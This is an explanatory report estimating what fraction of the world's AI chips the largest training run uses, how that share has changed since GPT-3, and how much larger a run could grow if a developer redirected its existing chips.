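# How much of the world's AI compute the largest training run uses, and how fast that share could rise

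## What the share is and how it is measured

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, working together for weeks or months. Even the largest of these training runs uses only a small part of the world's AI chips. Most of the others serve finished models to users, rank advertisements, run smaller experiments or are in the data centres of companies not involved in the run.

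The share is the fraction of the world's AI chips that the largest training run uses. Training runs normally grow as manufacturers deliver chips and companies build data centres to hold them, which takes years. A developer that moved existing chips onto one run would not have to wait for those deliveries, and neither would a government that made several developers pool their chips. How much the largest run could grow this way depends first of all on its current share, because a smaller share leaves more existing chips to add.

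### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of a neural network's multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia sells the most, as graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total FLOP in a training run measures its size, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed.

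Training a language model now has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text while a training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next piece of text better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Inference means running a trained model, for users or for the developer's own research. It doesn't change the parameters, but it can use the same kinds of chips as training, so developers can move chips from inference to training.

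The largest run is the one that uses the most FLOP to produce a single model, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning but not preparatory experiments. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act count compute in much the same way. They exclude exploratory research that only teaches the staff something. They include compute used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards. For example, if a model generates 100 samples and only the best 10 go into training, the compute for all 100 counts.

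AI chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Nvidia's older A100 reaches 624 trillion, so it counts as a little under a third of an H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) therefore lists one batch of 147,645 A100s as 46,554 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two stocks with the same number of H100e may not be equally good for one large training run.

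### The size of a run

Four numbers fix the size of a run:

**FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration**

The European Commission gives developers the same formula, with duration in seconds, for working out whether a model crosses the AI Act's compute thresholds. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation.

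Another way to estimate a training run's FLOP requires no knowledge of the hardware. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this rule, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Outsiders often know only the number of parameters and tokens, so to estimate the number of chips they also have to assume a peak speed, a utilisation and a duration.

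Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for results from one another. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines the usual measure as the number of tokens a run processes each second, multiplied by the FLOP each token requires and divided by the peak speed.

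Measured values vary widely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a family of Meta language models, reports 43% on 8,192 H100s and 38% on 16,384 H100s during a stage with much longer texts. A much smaller training effort described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 56%. Epoch AI puts the typical rate for large distributed runs at around 30–50%. Some newer figures are far lower. Pretraining in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran at 21% of the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's B300 chip in steady operation, or 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

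### From the run to the share

The global stock is all the AI chips installed and working in the world at a given date, in H100e. A run's share of chips is the fraction of that stock which it occupies while it lasts. It follows that

**largest run = share × global stock**

where the run, too, is a number of H100e. With utilisation, duration and number format fixed, a run's FLOP rise in step with its chips, so the growth factor of the largest run is the product of two others, the growth factor of the share and the growth factor of the stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year and the largest run grows fivefold, the share must have doubled.

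The share can never exceed 1, a limit that a growth curve for training runs does not show. A run on 2% of the world's chips could grow at most 50-fold through reallocation (moving existing chips from other uses or users). If its share instead doubled every year, it would reach 1 in under six years. After that, the largest run could grow no faster than the stock unless it also ran longer or more efficiently. The factor by which the largest run could grow on existing chips alone is its headroom. Headroom is at most one divided by the share, and it is lower for anyone who controls less than the whole stock.

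Holding utilisation fixed is probably a mild simplification. Epoch AI also breaks the growth of training compute into factors that multiply together, and it considered utilisation as an additional factor. Only 22 of the models in its data had a utilisation estimate, and utilisation trended slightly upward among them.

Counting the stock is harder than defining it. You et al. estimate how many chips have been sold (since 2022, in Nvidia's case), mostly by dividing manufacturers' revenue by the price per chip. They do not subtract chips that have since failed or been retired, and a sold chip may not be installed for months. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation. If the same were true everywhere, a training run using 2% of the chips sold would be using 2.9% of the chips in operation, and it could grow at most about 34-fold, not 50-fold.

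### Share of chips and share of a year's work

Suppose the world has 10 million H100e and the largest run uses 200,000 of them for 73 days. (These numbers are invented; Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the real stock at around 20 million.) The run occupies 2% of the chips while it lasts. But 73 days is a fifth of a year, and those chips are free for other work the rest of the time. The run therefore uses a fifth of 2%, or 0.4%, of the compute the stock could supply in a year.

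Calculating the share of a year's work in FLOP gives the same answer. This share is the run's FLOP divided by the FLOP that the global stock could perform in a year at the same utilisation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the run uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the whole stock could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year.

The 2% and 0.4% figures are both correct, but only the 2% is a share of chips. If the 0.4% were mistaken for a share of chips, it would imply that the run could grow 250-fold by reallocation, when the ceiling is 50-fold.

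If the developer keeps the same run going for 146 days, its FLOP double and its share of a year's work rises to 0.8%. Its share of chips stays at 2% because no more chips have been redirected to it. Lengthening a run makes it larger, but slowly, and doesn't change how much it could grow through reallocating chips.

Actual runs have grown partly by getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the compute of frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year. It also divided each run's FLOP by the run's duration and scaled the result to exactly one year, which reduced the growth rate to 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3). Longer runs therefore contributed a factor of about 1.5 a year, though the wide interval makes this a rough figure. If both trends continued, they would meet around March 2029, when a frontier run would last a full year.

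The share of chips is the right measure for a question about sudden reallocation. Estimates that start from FLOP tend to give the share of a year's computation instead. Dividing that share by the fraction of the year that the run lasted converts it to a share of chips.

### One run, one developer, all training

Statements about how much of the world's compute "goes to training" may refer to different quantities. One run's share covers the chips used to train a single model. One developer's share covers everything a company uses, including experiments and inference for its customers. The share of all training covers every developer's training, including small models and failed trials.

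In the invented case, suppose the developer behind the largest run has 1 million chips, or 10% of the world's stock, and all training worldwide uses 3 million, or 30%. The largest run's share is still 2%. Mistaking the 30% for that share would make it seem that the run could grow about threefold at most. The larger pools matter because the run could draw chips from them. It would grow fivefold if it used all of the developer's chips, and 15-fold if it used every training chip in the world.

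Meta's figures show how much smaller a training run can be than the compute its developer owns. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned over 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and by then it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. That is about a third of the cluster and less than 5% of what the company owned. Much of the rest went to recommending posts and advertisements. Developers also use compute for experiments at various scales before a final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* concludes that final runs make up less than half of that spending, based on evidence that became available when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public.

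A developer's share also depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their chips from cloud companies, so their shares by ownership would be close to zero. Use is the better guide to what a developer could redirect. It is still an imprecise measure, because cloud companies also run the two developers' models for their own customers, on chips that the developers may have no power to reassign.

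### Number formats and the convention for calculations

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the chip performs more operations per second but with less precision. NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and about 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. Its table also lists speeds twice as high, but these apply only to networks in which a regular pattern of the numbers is zero ("sparsity"). Mistaking the 8-bit speed with sparsity for the 16-bit speed without it would therefore overstate the chip's speed by a factor of four.

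The choice of number format has little effect on chip counts measured in H100e. Nvidia's GB200, for example, is worth 2.53 H100e at either 8-bit or 16-bit speed. But the choice can change a run's share when FLOP are converted into chips. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days needs 200,000 H100s based on their 16-bit peak speed and 100,000 based on their 8-bit peak, which lowers its share from 2% to 1%.

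In practice, 8-bit training is less than twice as fast as 16-bit training. The software in *LLMQ* (2025), which trains models on consumer GPUs, ran about 50% faster at 8 bits than at 16 once the models were large enough. Some steps have to stay at 16 bits. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these made up about 9% of the operations, which alone would cap the gain at around 83%, and overheads reduce it further. Large runs may also mix formats. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes pretraining that combined 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. The effective peak is then an average weighted towards the slower operations, because they take longer. If half the operations run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and half at 2 × 10¹⁵, the effective peak is 1.33 × 10¹⁵ rather than the simple average of 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

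The calculations in the following sections assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a 100-day run unless they state otherwise. One H100e then performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, per run. A run on 100,000 H100e therefore performs 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 290,000 H100e. The same figures apply to an 8-bit run that reaches 20% of the 8-bit peak, since the work done per second is the same. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) similarly states the speed of 4-bit training as a percentage of the 16-bit peak.

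A utilisation of 40% is the middle of Epoch's typical range and close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3. It looks high compared with the Beam figures, and Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining when it converts the FLOP of MiniMax's and Z.ai's models into chip-hours. If 40% is too high, the share is underestimated. If a run of known FLOP and duration reached only 20%, it needed twice as many chips, so its share was twice as large and the ceiling on its growth half as high. When a developer discloses the number of chips, the share of chips can be calculated without assuming a utilisation, so a disclosed chip count is better evidence than an estimate that starts from FLOP.

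## How large the share is now and how it has changed

The largest training run in late 2026 probably uses between 1% and 2% of the world's working AI chips. This is a guess, because the largest run with a published estimate dates from 2025. That run produced Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and probably used 1.5–2% of the AI chips working at the time. The share grew quickly until about 2022 but doesn't seem to have grown much since, and it may have fallen.

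### Counting the stock

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so the count starts from company accounts.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among the company's chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides by price to estimate how many of each were sold. For the first quarter of 2025, it attributes about $19.3 billion to the B200, which at $37,000 each comes to about 521,000 chips. Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so these chips added about 1.3 million H100e to the stock in three months.

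The same approach works for AMD, but Google, Amazon and Huawei need other methods. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's statements give a rough idea of what Google spends, and the production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin gives a price per chip. For Amazon's Trainium2, the main evidence is a number Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei it is industry analysts' estimates.

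Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the computing power of a Hopper, so the model's total is about 0.9 million H100e below Huang's figures, or about 5% of the stock at that date.

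The figures for Amazon and Google are less certain. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a reduction of around 0.7 million H100e, because it began using Amazon's own disclosure instead of inferring the number from the size of Amazon's data centres. An error about which generations of chips a company has can matter more than an error about how many it has. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only 5%, because it now thought that Google had switched to newer models sooner.

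According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most estimates for individual chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The error in the total should be smaller because some errors in the individual estimates will cancel, although a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect most of the stock at once. The quarterly sales in Epoch's data add up to 9.6 million H100e by the end of March 2025. This is close to a separate estimate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in April 2025, which put the stock at 10 million at the time of writing.

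Chips have to be installed after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale before the chips reach a cloud company, for example when it sells to a manufacturer that builds them into servers. Epoch AI therefore allows for a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. With a lag of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, there were about 12 million. The lag makes this much difference only because the stock multiplies by 2.6 every year, so the latest quarter's sales are about a fifth of the total.

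The table gives the stock in millions of H100e. The rows up to mid-2025 are sums of the quarterly sales Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. They are slightly too high for Amazon, given the later revision. The 2023 figures leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei because the data cover those companies only from 2024. The last row is a projection, explained below.

| Date | Sold | Running, with a lag of one quarter | Running, with a lag of two quarters |
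|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Mid-2025 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| End of 2026 (projected) | 53 | 44 | 34 |

### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to disagree. In January 2026 it found that global AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

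Most of the difference comes from 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and quarterly additions grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. The January estimate fits a single trend line to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025, so it includes the rush, while the October estimate starts after it. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It could also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had only just begun to ship its next one, Rubin.

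For late 2026 the lower rate is the better guide. When additions slow down, the stock keeps growing at its old pace for a while, then converges on the growth rate of the additions. In 2025 the stock grew about 2.9-fold, from 6.9 to 20 million H100e, as about 13 million were added. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would come to 33 million and bring the total sold to 53 million by the end of the year, just over 2.6 times the total a year earlier.

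Two later findings fit this projection. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It also put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, a 2.5-fold increase from the January data's figure of about 0.8 million for a year earlier. With a lag of one or two quarters, 34 to 44 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026. The calculations below use 40 million.

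### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column shows each developer's median estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e running at the time, assuming installation takes one quarter.

| Developer | Chips used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Part of the running stock |
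|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. If only 12 million H100e were running, their share was about half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and uses of AI outside chatbots, such as recommending posts and generating video.

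The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates how many chips that much power could run, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An estimate based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 is nearly the same, at 1.64 million H100e.

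The main evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Two Amazon sites offer some support for that figure. One in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and one in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

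The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta own many chips that their AI labs don't use. Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting chips not yet installed, which was a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company had. But Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, and part of the other half runs services that have little to do with DeepMind. DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e is therefore about a third of Google's total. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, and its Superintelligence Labs used less than half of them.

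Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A chip that Anthropic rents from Google counts towards Google's total by ownership and Anthropic's by use, so adding the two totals counts it twice. A chip's user can also change without a change in owner. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

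OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's stock, at least recently. It rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. With a one-quarter lag, OpenAI's share of the running stock rose from about 8% to 11% during 2025. A developer's share can rise without its largest training run's share rising, because the developer may use the extra chips for customers or experiments.

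### Grok 4 and the chips of mid-2025

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. xAI released the model in July 2025. The closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, have no published estimates of training compute.

At 40% utilisation, a run of that size needs about 145,000 H100e for 100 days. With installation taking one quarter, 9.6 million H100e were running in mid-2025, and

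**share of chips = 145,000 / 9,600,000 ≈ 1.5%**

In a full year, the same 9.6 million H100e could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so

**share of a year's work = 5 × 10²⁶ / 1.2 × 10²⁹ ≈ 0.4%**

The run used 1.5% of the chips then operating, so someone who controlled all of them could have made it at most 66 times larger. If chips took two quarters to install, only 6.9 million H100e were operating, so the run's share was 2.1% and it could have been at most 48 times larger.

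The duration and utilisation are assumptions, but the size of xAI's data centre limits their plausible values. Colossus 1 was the company's only large enough site at the time. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 100,000 H100e from September 2024 and 200,000 from mid-February 2025. If xAI had used the whole site for Grok 4, the run would have taken 72 days at 40% utilisation and the share would have been 2.1%, or 2.9% with the smaller stock.

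If utilisation was only 20%, a 100-day run would have needed 290,000 H100e, more than Colossus 1 had. With 200,000 H100e, the run would have lasted about 145 days, slightly longer than the time between mid-February and the release. Utilisation could therefore have been this low only if the run used the whole site almost from the day it reached that size, or if xAI did part of the work earlier on fewer chips. The share would not rise far above 2–3% in either case. It could have been lower than 1.5% if xAI spread pretraining and reinforcement learning over a longer period.

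### The share since 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning. The world had hardly any AI chips then, so the run's share of them would mean little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6).

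The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to an older calculation from Epoch AI. The compute used by the largest training runs grew faster, at fivefold a year, which suggests that their share of a year's computing roughly doubled every year in the early 2020s.

Particular models allow a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the two, which comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 90 H100e running for 100 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 6,000 H100e for 100 days.

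The stock in those years has to be estimated backwards from Nvidia's 2022 sales, which were about 270,000 H100e. If the stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold that year, the new chips made up 57% of the year-end total, which was therefore around 480,000 H100e. The same growth rate gives about 320,000 in mid-2022 and 60,000 in mid-2020. On these estimates, training GPT-3 used 0.15% of the stock of Nvidia chips at the time, and training GPT-4 used 1.9%. Nvidia's chips now make up a little over 60% of the world's AI compute. If that was also true then, GPT-3 used about 0.1% of the world's AI compute and GPT-4 about 1.2%.

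| Model | Training | Chips needed for 100 days (H100e) | Running stock (H100e) | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 6,000 | about 500,000 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 145,000 | 9.6 million | 1.5% |

The early figures are all uncertain by at least a factor of two, but the share clearly rose between GPT-3 and GPT-4, by more than tenfold, and then barely changed over the next three years.

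That looks odd given that the compute used in training runs has grown fivefold a year and the stock of AI compute 3.3-fold, which should have raised the share about 1.5-fold a year. Part of the explanation is that the fivefold trend is fitted to many models, whereas the share depends only on the largest. GPT-4 used far more compute than most other models when it appeared. The trend line rose steeply as competitors caught up, but the compute used in the largest run grew only 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or about threefold a year.

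The other part is the length of the runs. Adjusted for duration, Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier training compute was only 3.2-fold a year, almost the same as the growth of the stock since 2022. These figures suggest that longer runs have kept raising the largest run's share of a year's computation, while its share of chips has stayed about level. The interval around 3.2 is wide, though, so the figures are equally consistent with a slow rise or fall in the share of chips.

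The largest data centre's share of the running stock has also been stable. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. The record site held about 3% of the running stock in September 2024 (Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e), December 2025 (Amazon's site in Indiana, with 470,000) and May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, with 760,000). As long as developers keep a training run within one site, the run's share cannot go much above 3%.

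### Whether the share has stalled or fallen

Grok 4 is now more than a year old, and the world's stock of AI compute has grown about fourfold since xAI trained it. If no larger run has taken place, the largest run's share has fallen below 0.4%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though OpenAI had far more chips by August. A developer can improve its models without a larger training run, for instance by doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller pretrained model, which is also cheaper to run for customers. If other developers made the same choice, the largest training run may not have grown for a while.

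There is no estimate of a run larger than Grok 4, but one several times that size could easily have gone unrecorded. Leading developers publish little about how they train their models, and Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The compute available for such a run has also grown. The largest site had 200,000 H100e when xAI was training Grok 4 and 760,000 in May 2026, and OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025.

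The sites also give an upper limit for late 2026. In June Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach 1.1 million H100e in July. It expected three others to reach about 1 million in the autumn: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and the QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. These were projections, and construction often runs late, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026.

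The next table assumes 1.1 million H100e at the largest site, a running stock of 40 million H100e, and a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation. The rows range from a run no larger than Grok 4's to one that uses the whole site. The 70% row is based on Grok 4, which needed about 70% of Colossus 1 if its training took 100 days. The one-third row is based on Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 32,000 chips when Meta had a cluster of 100,000.

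| Largest run in late 2026 | Chips (H100e) | FLOP | Share of chips | Share of a year's work | Most it could grow on existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as Grok 4 | 145,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.4% | 0.1% | 280-fold |
| A third of the largest site | 370,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.9% | 0.25% | 110-fold |
| 70% of the largest site | 770,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.9% | 0.5% | 52-fold |
| The whole of the largest site | 1,100,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.8% | 0.75% | 36-fold |

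The estimate of 1–2% comes from the two middle rows, which seem the most likely. The top row is right only if no developer beat the record for more than a year while developers' compute multiplied. The bottom row is right only if one developer had sole use of a whole site for 100 days soon after it was finished, but Colossus 2 also serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would exceed the figures in the table, reaching about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A run of that size would need over 1.2 million H100e for 100 days, more than any single site was expected to have. It would have to last longer or use several sites at once, and a run across several sites could have a share above 3%.

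Better data on chip sales would not narrow the range much. If 34 or 44 million H100e were running instead of 40 million, every share in the table would change by less than a fifth, whereas the possible sizes of the run span a factor of nearly eight. The shares in the three rows based on site size don't depend on utilisation, because they are calculated from the number of chips.

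## What one developer could redirect

A leading developer that used all its chips for one training run could probably make that run about ten times as large as the largest run of late 2026. If it kept serving its customers and used only its research chips, the run could be about half that size. Both estimates are rough because no leading developer publishes how much of its compute goes to the training runs that produce its models.

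A developer divides its chips among final training runs, other research and inference for users. The other research includes running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the developer never releases. The developer's staff also use finished models in their work, and Anthropic counts this use as research in its accounts.

### Research and customers

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which counts final training runs as research. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference.

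The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $1 billion of research compute as one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which put the full cost at $2 billion, and added the $3 billion listed for training.

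Newer evidence on Anthropic comes from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and free access to its model, Claude, took at most another 7%. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use.

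| Developer and period | Research, including final runs | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The two developers' splits moved in opposite directions, so there is no standard split to apply to a developer that discloses nothing. The calculations below assume a research share of one half, OpenAI's most recent figure. For Anthropic, the share would be closer to two-thirds.

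### Final runs

Only part of the research compute goes to final training runs. Epoch AI first estimated how much for OpenAI alone, then added figures for MiniMax and Z.ai in March 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

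All three central estimates are below 30%. Epoch AI made them by listing the models each company released, allowing a lag of about a quarter because companies pay for training some months before release. For most models, it took the training FLOP from its own database, converted them to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the research spending in the denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's figure may be too high, since the company disclosed what it paid others for research compute but not the cost of its own hardware.

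Epoch AI warns that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle between runs or after a failed job, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. This matters less for reallocation because a company pays for the chips it rents even when they are idle. Its spending is therefore a fair guide to how many chips it could redirect.

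A bigger problem is that the figures cover only three companies. OpenAI is the only leading developer among them, and its figure is from 2024. Its final training runs may have used a smaller share of its research compute since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research compute was projected to cost about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion, yet GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

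### How much larger the run could be

If research takes half of a developer's compute and final runs take 30% of that half, then final runs take 15% of the total. Moving every chip to one run would give it 1/0.15, or 6.7 times, the compute that final runs get on average. In general,

**growth factor = 1 / (research's part of all compute × final runs' part of research)**

The 30% figure is deliberately cautious. The next table uses the three companies' own figures, still on the assumption that research takes half of all compute. The middle column is for a developer that moves only its research chips and keeps serving its customers.

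| Final runs' part of research compute | Growth using research chips only | Growth using all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (cautious assumption) | 3.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 4.4-fold | 8.8-fold |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 8.1-fold | 16-fold |
| 9.6% (OpenAI, 2024) | 10-fold | 21-fold |

These factors can be misleading because they compare the enlarged run with a yearly average, and a developer doesn't train its models at a constant rate. While its largest run is under way, that run may already use a much larger share of the fleet than the average, leaving less compute to add.

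GPT-4.5's training run probably used a much larger share of OpenAI's chips while it lasted than the 7% of compute that OpenAI's final runs averaged over the year. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the start of that year and 386,000 at the end, so if its fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it had about 200,000 in the middle of the year. The run therefore occupied between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips, and using all of them would have made it two to five times as large. The yearly average would have suggested 14 times.

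So 6.7-fold is a cautious estimate of growth over average use, but it isn't a minimum for every run. The developer's fleet also has to be large compared with its current run, as OpenAI's was by the end of 2025. A run on 100,000 H100s, the top of the range for GPT-4.5, would have occupied 6% of that fleet and could have grown 17-fold.

### A check against Grok 4

The size of a developer's fleet gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on how the developer divides its compute. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have performed about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

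The 12-fold estimate is larger than the 6.7-fold one because it starts from a smaller run. The 6.7-fold estimate starts from 15% of OpenAI's fleet, or 261,000 H100e, while the 12-fold estimate starts from Grok 4, which needed about 145,000 H100e for 100 days. The first run is 1.8 times as large as the second, and 6.7 times 1.8 is 12. If OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its research compute, they averaged only about 84,000 H100e, fewer than Grok 4 used. Growth from that average would be 21-fold.

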